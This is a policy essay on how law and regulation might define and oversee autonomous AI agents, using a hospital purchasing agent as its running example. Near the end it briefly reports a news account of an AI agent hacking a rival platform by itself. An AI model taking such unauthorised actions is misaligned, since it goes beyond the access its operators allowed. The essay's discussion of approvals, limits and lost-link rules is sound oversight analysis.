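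The model law's drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because both might imply that software has a will of its own. They distinguished systems that always give the same output for the same input from systems that do not, but applied the same rules to both. The model law binds no one in a country until that country enacts it, and other laws on AI, data protection and consumers take precedence over it.

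### When a score is the decision

European data-protection law is stricter about missing human review when software affects a person's life. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers refusing a loan but not choosing which brand of printer paper to order. Decisions covered by the article are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

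The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee press a button at the end. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sends the score to banks.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase the data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

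The Court disagreed with that last point. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The referring German court had found that banks drew "strongly" on the score and refused almost all applicants with a low one. In those circumstances, calculating the score was itself an automated decision, even though another company sent the refusal letter.

The Court also considered what would happen if it ruled the other way. SCHUFA would not have to explain its reasoning, because it would only have prepared a decision that the bank made. The bank could not explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, so the person refused the loan could not get an explanation from either company.

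Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, observes that the ruling depends on a finding of fact about how banks behaved. The same score could be a decision at one bank and only information at another. The Court did not specify a percentage, so whether "almost all" covers a bank that refuses 80 per cent of low scorers is open to argument.

A recruitment company's AI agent might score 400 applicants for an employer. If the employer interviews only the top ten and never opens the other files, the scores have probably determined the outcome for the other 390 people. If recruiters instead read every file and often interview people with low scores, the scores alone have probably not determined any outcome. To apply the ruling, a regulator needs records of how often people went against the agent's advice.

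The same reasoning applies less clearly when one company both runs the agent and makes the final decision. The Court was worried about a gap between two companies, which does not exist if the employer owns the software and can explain it. A claimant could still argue that the decision was solely automated despite a quick human approval.

The SCHUFA ruling rests on the existing wording of Article 22, which the EU has been considering changing. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised a Commission proposal to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, then appeared to drop the changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital-rights groups.

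### California's test of the reviewer

California first proposed a rule with much the same scope as SCHUFA. The *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) from the state's privacy agency, the CPPA, applied to technology that replaced human decision-making or "substantially" facilitated it. Technology substantially facilitated a decision if a person used its output as "a key factor" in making it. A credit score that a loan officer treated as the main consideration would have qualified.

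The agency narrowed the rule after public comments. The final definition covers technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which it does only if a business uses the output to decide "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
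- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the agency wanted to concentrate on higher-risk uses for now, simplify compliance and bring the rule closer to those of other jurisdictions. The agency may revisit the definition later. It also removed insurance and criminal justice from the list of "significant decisions" to which the duties apply, but kept lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

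The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They will have to tell people beforehand that they use it, explain on request how it reached a result, and in many cases let people opt out. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it gives people a proper appeal to a human.

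The European and Californian tests can produce different results for the same loan. In the table's example, one company's AI agent scores applicants and a separate lender uses the scores.

| What the lender does with a low score | EU after SCHUFA | California |
|---|---|---|
| Its computer refuses the loan | Automated decision | Covered |
| An untrained clerk confirms the refusal | Probably an automated decision | Covered, because the clerk cannot interpret the score |
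| A trained officer reads the whole file, but refuses in almost all cases | The score may still be the decision | Not covered |
| A trained officer reads the whole file and often lends anyway | Probably not an automated decision | Not covered |

The two rules differ in the third row. California's test concerns the reviewer's knowledge, work and authority, whereas the European ruling concerns how strongly the score influences the outcome. The European test can miss careful review, since an officer who checks every file thoroughly might still agree with the score 98 per cent of the time because it is very accurate. Under California's test, an officer might meet every condition on paper but only glance at the file for ten seconds. That officer should fail, because the rule requires actual review and analysis, but an investigator would need to know how long the officer spent.

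### Grading agents by the user's role

None of these rules grades agents by how autonomous they are, although researchers have proposed several ways to do so. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), for example, defines five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
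| 2 | Collaborator | They plan and work together, and either can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone except where it needs approval or gets stuck |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch it and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a less capable one run unattended. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate in a particular environment. An insurer or online marketplace could then require a certificate without examining the agent itself.

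The fourth level is very broad. It includes both an agent that requests approval for every payment over $10 and one that requests it only before deleting a company's customer database. The first agent might send its user 30 requests a day, while the second might send none for a year. A certificate would have to list the actions that need approval, and a lawyer would find that list more useful than the level number.

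Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), describe an agent along four dimensions rather than by a single number: its autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its generality (the range of tasks it can handle). They apply this method to systems as different as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Waymo's robotaxi. Both can choose their next move without a person, but only the robotaxi's mistakes can injure someone.

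A profile with four dimensions is more informative than a single level, but it is harder to turn into a rule. Legislators would have to decide which combinations matter. They might require a licence for agents with both high autonomy and high efficacy, but not for unsupervised programs that only sort photographs. They would still need to set cut-offs for both autonomy and efficacy.

### Measuring what agents do

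Establishing an agent's level by running it on test tasks can be expensive, and dangerous if the agent has real accounts. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon and colleagues propose instead reading the agent's orchestration code, the program around the AI model that gives the model tools, passes messages to it and determines when it stops. They score the code for the impact the agent can have and the oversight it is under, and demonstrate the method on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework from Microsoft.

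An inspector can answer some questions within minutes by reading an agent's code. AutoGen, for example, has had a setting that controls whether an agent requests human input always, never, or only when it is about to finish. But the inspector can't tell from the code whether the person reads the requests before agreeing to them, and may learn little about what the model will try to do with a broad tool, such as one that runs any command on a computer. The assessment also goes out of date when a user connects the agent to a bank account.

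Developers can supplement this with data on how people use their agents. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic timed how long its programming agent, Claude Code, worked in each turn, from receiving an instruction to stopping. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026.

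The company also found that new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. A law that measured oversight by counting approvals would therefore underestimate how much oversight they still exercise.

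Running time is therefore a poor threshold by itself. An agent may run for 45 minutes under close watch, or transfer money in ten seconds with nobody watching. The figures also cover one company's product, used mostly by programmers, who can often test the agent's work and undo it. They don't show how closely a patient or a tenant would supervise an agent.

### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, one of the first government frameworks specifically for agents. The voluntary framework advises organisations to assess risks before deploying an agent and to limit them by restricting its tools and access to data. The risk depends partly on the agent's autonomy, but also on whether it can change records or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible.

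The framework recommends that organisations choose when a person must approve an action, such as before a payment or a permanent deletion. It also warns about automation bias and suggests checking over time whether human oversight still works. A company following this advice might let an agent answer routine customer questions on its own but require approval for refunds above a set amount. The company would not need to work out an overall level of autonomy for the agent.

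No law appears to have adopted any of the proposed scales for agents. China's draft export controls contain numerical thresholds, but these measure how well an agent performs, not how much a person supervises it. The EU's AI Act comes closest because it makes the required oversight depend partly on a system's "level of autonomy", but it doesn't define any levels. The technical standards supporting this duty could define them, and the postponement to December 2027 gives the people writing the standards some time to do so.

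## Whether the military tests can classify AI agents

Several writers have connected the debate about autonomous weapons with civilian AI, but none of them seems to have checked whether the military tests can classify ordinary software agents. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) apply one legal analysis to systems ranging "from lethal drones to cancer diagnostics". In *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence*, Kowalczewska (2024) compares the EU's AI Act with the UN weapons talks and finds that both treat some uses as unacceptable and require people to oversee the risky ones that remain. She also finds that the weapons talks focus mainly on the user, especially the commander, while the Act focuses more on the provider.

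*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites Heyns's 2017 argument that "meaningful human control", a phrase from the weapons debate, should guide AI in general. The phrase has spread to self-driving cars and medicine, according to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*.

Some campaigners against autonomous weapons look to civilian law for help, just as some lawyers look to weapons policy for help with civilian AI. On 1 September 2026, during the last week of the UN expert group's talks, the peace group PEACEMOMO and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, held a side event in Geneva. According to UNODA, it compared the EU's AI Act with South Korea's AI Framework Act to examine how "human judgment and control" could work in practice and what this implied for the weapons talks. The Korean law had been in full effect only since January,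 according to Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*.

Others doubt that the military ideas work well even for weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) blames much of the deadlock in the UN talks on states insisting on using "meaningful human control" to separate acceptable from unacceptable weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that lawyers should spend less time defining autonomous weapons and more time specifying what people must do to control them.

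### A hospital's purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital clerk uses an AI agent to buy gloves, masks and other supplies. The clerk can run the same agent in four settings:

- Click: the clerk chooses the goods, the agent fills the basket, and the clerk clicks to buy.
- Approval: the agent proposes each order and places it if the clerk approves.
- List: the agent buys items the clerk has named, within a budget, and the clerk can cancel.
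- Goal: the clerk tells the agent to keep the wards stocked through the winter at the lowest cost, and the agent decides what to buy and from whom.

No court or regulator seems to have applied the military tests to such an agent. The classifications here are therefore inferences from the tests' wording, and a lawyer could dispute several of them.

### Who chose the purchase

Under both the Pentagon's directive and the UN text, a person must have picked out a particular target or group of targets, not just named a class of targets. This works badly for shopping if taken literally, because a clerk who lists "nitrile gloves, medium" and a brand has named a type of product, much as a commander might name a model of tank. The list setting would count as just as autonomous as the goal setting.

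That result doesn't fit the reason for the rule. It matters who picks between two tanks of the same model because one may be alone in a field and the other beside a school, whereas two boxes of the same glove are interchangeable. Purchases differ in other ways, such as the seller, the price and the quantity, so it makes more sense to treat the whole deal as the "target". If the clerk has fixed the product, the quantity and a maximum price, and named three suppliers, the agent is choosing within a small group that a person picked, like a drone that attacks any tank in one formation. If the agent may buy the gloves from any website, it is choosing which seller to trust with the hospital's money, and it might choose a counterfeiter.

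With this adjustment, the selection test separates the goal setting from the other three fairly well. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division, in which the user keeps "goal autonomy" while the agent has "solution autonomy", the freedom to choose the means.

But an agent with a vague goal also has to interpret it, for example by deciding what "stocked" means and whether "lowest cost" allows it to switch the operating theatres to a thinner glove. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) raises this problem for targeting, and argues that some agents built on language models take over initiative and interpretation from people. The military definitions cover only who selected the target, so they would miss a case where an agent buys exactly the products on its list but misreads the clerk's note about when to buy them.

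### What the agent could do, and how the clerk has set it

The Chair of the UN talks read the group's definition as a test of what a system is capable of. The hospital's agent uses the same model in all four settings, so a test of the model's capabilities would give the same result for each. Such a test would also cover nearly every general-purpose agent that can operate a web browser.

A narrower version, which covers only what the agent can do with the access it has now, is more useful. Feng and colleagues separate an agent's "agency", which depends partly on its tools, from its autonomy, which is how far its designers let it work without the user. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day unsupervised and still do very little. An agent with no means of payment can't buy anything, however capable its model is. If it controls a browser in which the clerk has saved a payment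 card, it can buy things even in the click setting.

An inspector could test this by withholding approval and checking whether an order can still go through. To pass, the hospital could have its bank ask the clerk to confirm each payment. Telling the agent to "always ask first" would be a much weaker safeguard, because the agent might not follow the instruction.

Classifying agents by intended use, the directive's other approach, would give each setting its own classification, but the clerk can change the setting in seconds. A civilian regulator who copied the Department of Defense's rule on weapons with an autonomous mode would have to review almost every agent that has an option to run without approval, even if its owner never uses the option. The Pentagon can order its crews to leave a mode switched off, and commanders can discipline anyone who disobeys, but a clerk working late may have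 no supervision.

Classifying each purchase would probably be better than classifying the agent. The UN exception already makes a drone's classification depend partly on the particular attack. This is easier to apply to software that records its settings every time it acts. The hospital's log could show that the clerk approved one order at 10:04 and that the agent placed the next one alone.

### When nobody answers

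Jamming cuts a drone off from its operator, while an AI agent loses contact with its user for more ordinary reasons, such as the clerk going on holiday or no longer reading notifications. The agent can usually still reach the shops, just as a jammed drone can still reach its target.

The Pentagon's 2012 lost-link rule, which barred a cut-off weapon from picking new targets, can be applied almost unchanged to the hospital's agent. After losing contact with the clerk, the agent would be allowed to complete orders the clerk had approved and keep buying items on the list, but not to add new items or suppliers. The click setting passes because nothing happens without the clerk. The approval setting also passes, unless the software treats silence as consent after, say, ten minutes. The goal setting fails because the agent keeps making new choices.

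This is the easiest of the military tests to try on an agent. An inspector can ignore its messages for a day and then look at what it bought. The inspector should also change something that day, for example make a listed glove unavailable, because an agent that behaves well when everything is in stock may pick a substitute when an item runs out.

But stopping is not always safe. If the agent halts because the clerk is ill, the wards could run out of gloves. It might also stop after buying a scanner but before booking the engineers to install it. The Pentagon accepts a similar trade-off for weapons, explaining in its 2023 glossary that minimising failure does not mean never engaging a target. A hospital could name a second person for the agent to contact, and let it reorder a few essentials for a week if neither that person nor the clerk replies. The agent would still pass, because that permission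 would itself be a list.

### Eighteen seconds for each approval

Suppose the clerk works for a large hospital group and approves 200 orders an hour, or one every 18 seconds. An Israeli officer described spending about as long, 20 seconds, on each target that the Lavender system had marked. Over an eight-hour shift, the clerk approves 1,600 orders. If the agent gets one in a hundred wrong, the clerk has to find 16 bad orders among 1,584 good ones that look much the same.

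If a proper check takes 90 seconds, one person can do 40 an hour, so the group needs five clerks. The group could instead require approval only for orders above £1,000. If those make up 5 per cent of the total, one clerk has ten to check each hour and can spend six minutes on each.

None of this changes the result of the selection test. The clerk has approved every order, so a person has selected every purchase, whether the check took six minutes or two seconds. Crootof and colleagues warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what men and machines are each better at. Lawmakers fall into it when they worry about an algorithm's weaknesses and simply add a person. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide first what the person is for. The clerk might be there to catch errors, to slow the process down, or to take the blame, and eighteen seconds may be enough for the last of these.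 Lawmakers would then regulate the person and the machine together, as regulators already do with railways and nuclear reactors.

Existing rules disagree about whether a system is still autonomous when a person has the right to cancel its actions. Under the directive, a weapon that an operator can stop still counts as autonomous, whereas EU drone law treats an aircraft as non-autonomous if the pilot can intervene. If the clerk has a stop button, the goal setting is therefore autonomous by the directive's rule but not by the EU's.

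A veto often gives more control over a purchase than over a missile, because the clerk can cancel an order before the supplier ships it or return the goods afterwards. If suppliers take two hours to dispatch and the agent places 200 orders an hour, the clerk can still cancel about 400 orders at any time. The clerk can sort them by price or product and notice that the agent has ordered the same gloves forty times, which would be hard to see while approving orders one by one. The list setting with a regular check like this may therefore give the clerk more control than the approval setting, although the selection test treats the two alike.

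A veto does not help once an AI agent has bought a non-refundable flight or paid a fraudster. A workable rule might count a veto as control only while it can still undo the act and someone is watching. The British test for self-driving cars includes only the second condition.

### Agents that instruct other agents

The hospital might use two agents. One works out what the wards need and writes a list, and the other buys only what is on the list. An inspector who examines only the buying agent will see the list setting, even though the two agents together operate in the goal setting.

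Military command software raises the same difficulty, but the directive helps because it defines an operator as a person, so software cannot select a target on an operator's behalf. The scale from Feng and colleagues instead defines a user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI", so an agent that seeks approval from another agent can still have a user in the approver's role. That definition is reasonable for engineers who design systems of many agents, but a law that copied it would let a company meet an approval requirement with a second program.

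Software can also shape a choice without making it. In the approval setting, the agent may have looked at 4,000 offers and shown the clerk three. SIPRI notes that the UN definition of autonomous weapons excludes such software. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes a category of autonomous weapons that use AI for "targeting or battlefield decisions", which might cover some of it. Reed and colleagues favour the narrower view on responsibility. They accept that people may come to approve an AI's suggestions without checking them, but they expect the organisation to guard against this through training and procedures.

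For civilian agents, the most sensible boundary seems to include all the software between a person's last real decision and the payment. That would make the hospital's two agents one system. The boundary would be harder to apply when several companies are involved. Reed and colleagues point out that the developer knows how the model tends to fail, the user knows what the model is for, and nobody in the chain sees the whole. The Pentagon can make its contractors hand over much of this information as a condition of sale, but a hospital that pays a monthly subscription has far less bargaining power.

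### Budgets and step limits

For a purchasing agent, the nearest equivalents of the range and payload thresholds in export rules are limits on money, time and suppliers. The hospital can make these limits fairly hard to exceed by enforcing them outside the agent, for example with a payment card that the bank blocks once spending reaches £5,000 in a month.

If the cap is £500 per order, an agent can place 40 orders of £499 and spend £19,960, so the hospital also needs a cap on the total. A spending limit is also a poor measure of autonomy. An agent with £50 in the goal setting is more autonomous than one with £50,000 in the list setting, even though it is less worrying.

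Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes limiting the number of consecutive actions an agent may take by itself, which does measure autonomy. In the argument's simplest form, if people know from experience that all sequences of up to, say, 49 actions carry very low risk, they can treat a sequence of 50 as low risk and allow it. Sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions would stay prohibited. Osogami prefers to count actions because an agent can observe its own actions directly, whereas nobody can fully observe their effects on the world.

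If each purchase takes five actions (search, compare, choose, pay and save the receipt), a limit of 50 actions would make the agent stop after every ten purchases. At 200 purchases an hour, it would contact the clerk every three minutes, and the clerk would see ten orders together. This is a much lighter burden than an approval every 18 seconds.

Osogami's proposal assumes that each single action is harmless because developers can identify harmful actions and remove them in advance. This assumption fails for payments. The same "pay" action is harmless at £20 and disastrous at £2 million, while an agent could compare prices 5,000 times in a row without hurting anyone. Osogami is concerned with human extinction, so the proposal's poor fit with a hospital's glove budget is only a minor criticism. But a regulator of ordinary agents would need both a step limit and a spending limit.

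### Where each test draws the line

The table shows whether the hospital's agent would count as autonomous in each setting, assuming the list names the suppliers as well as the goods.

| Test | Click | Approval | List | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did software choose this purchase? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Could the agent buy alone with its present access? | Yes, if it can reach a payment card | Yes, if it can reach a payment card | Yes | Yes |
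| Does it make new choices when the clerk is away? | No | No, unless silence counts as consent | No | Yes |
| Is the clerk unable to stop it? | No | No | No | No, if the stop button works |
| Did software choose, counting every connected agent? | No | No, if a person approves | Yes, if another agent wrote the list | Yes |
| Does it exceed a limit on money or steps? | Depends on the limit | Depends on the limit | Depends on the limit | Depends on the limit |

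The tests draw the line in different places. A capability test can classify all four settings as autonomous, and the EU's drone test can classify all four as not autonomous. The selection test and the old lost-link rule both draw the line between the list and the goal. Reed and colleagues define full autonomy as making and carrying out decisions without human approval, which seems to draw the line between approval and the list. If a legislator wrote "autonomous agent" into a statute without choosing among these tests, a court would have to choose one.

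### The case for borrowing

The selection test applies to the decades-old Harpy as well as to a drone with a neural network, because it does not depend on the technology inside the machine. Definitions of AI agents need this quality too. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* finds that leading technology companies disagree about whether an agent needs a language model, a memory or the ability to learn, and about whether a chatbot counts as a simple agent. CSIS recommends that US defence agencies record, among other things, what a system can start by itself and what needs a person's approval. A hospital could record this about its purchasing agent without knowing which model the agent uses.

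A list of consequential acts could replace the word "engage", which doesn't apply to AI agents. For a general-purpose agent, the list might include paying money, accepting a contract, permanently deleting records and giving someone access to an account. An agent would be autonomous for one of these acts if it both chose the specific object of the act and carried the act out without a person's approval. No legislature seems to have adopted this proposed wording.

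Lawmakers already write similar lists, but of fields rather than acts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025), the EU's high-risk areas include employment, essential services and law enforcement. The Korean act covers areas such as the evaluation of school students, and lets the government add others by presidential decree if they significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. A regulator could combine a list of fields with a list of acts, so that deleting a record needs a person's approval in a hospital but not in a photo album. Because agents acquire new tools faster than parliaments pass laws, the Korean method of adding to the list by decree would also help.

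A list of acts might make it unnecessary to define an autonomous agent. Laura Bruun of SIPRI concludes from earlier arms-control talks that a prohibition need not depend on a clearly defined class of weapons. By analogy, a law could require a person to approve any software-initiated payment above a certain sum, whether the software is an agent or a spreadsheet.

### The case against borrowing

One of a weapon's acts matters far more than the rest, and its designers know in advance which one. The hospital's agent can cause harm before it buys anything. It might send a supplier a spreadsheet containing patients' names, or agree to terms that let the supplier share the hospital's data. Each of these acts could go on the list, but an agent with a browser could always do something the list's writers had not thought of. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 newspaper report that an OpenAI agent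 had hacked a rival platform by itself, which a list of payments, contracts and deletions would not have covered.

Reed and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about applying lessons from other machines to AI agents. Regulators tend to test and certify a self-driving car for one activity before anyone may use it, and the rules are specific to that activity. But people adapt a general-purpose agent to thousands of activities after its developer releases it. The Pentagon's reviewers can ask what a drone will attack and where, while a reviewer of a general-purpose agent would not know whether a customer was going to use it to buy gloves or trade shares.

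Reviewing AI agents would also involve far more cases. The Pentagon went more than six years without needing a senior review, whereas CSIS cites a survey in which 35 per cent of organisations, across 116 countries, had begun to use agentic AI. No regulator could examine all of those agents individually, so companies would have to be able to apply any threshold themselves. The selection test is poorly suited to self-assessment, because a company that wants to avoid a duty can describe almost any arrangement as a list that a person approved.

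The most serious objection is that the Pentagon drew its line to decide which weapons need senior review, not who is responsible when something goes wrong. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility for lawful use rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", and did not limit this to one category of weapon. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) argues that although the Pentagon has a working definition of the weapons, the law on who is responsible for a wrongful killing has not caught up.

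Civil liability usually depends on other facts. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that British law often decides liability by what a person expected, knew or intended. Reed and colleagues add that legal responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took. Suppose the hospital's agent buys 4,000 boxes of non-sterile gloves for the operating theatres. The hospital will normally be bound to the seller in any of the four settings. If it tries to recover the loss from the agent's developer, a court would ask whether the developer had warned that the agent confuses similar products, and whether the hospital had set a spending cap.

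The selection test can supply evidence for that dispute. If the clerk put the wrong gloves on the list, the mistake was the clerk's. If the agent chose them to meet a goal, its design and the decision to give it so much freedom become more relevant. But whether the agent counts as autonomous should not decide who is liable. If the law excused users whenever an agent was autonomous, a hospital could reduce its liability by supervising less. Making users strictly liable only for autonomous agents would give the hospital a reason to keep a clerk at a screen, approving an order every 18 seconds.
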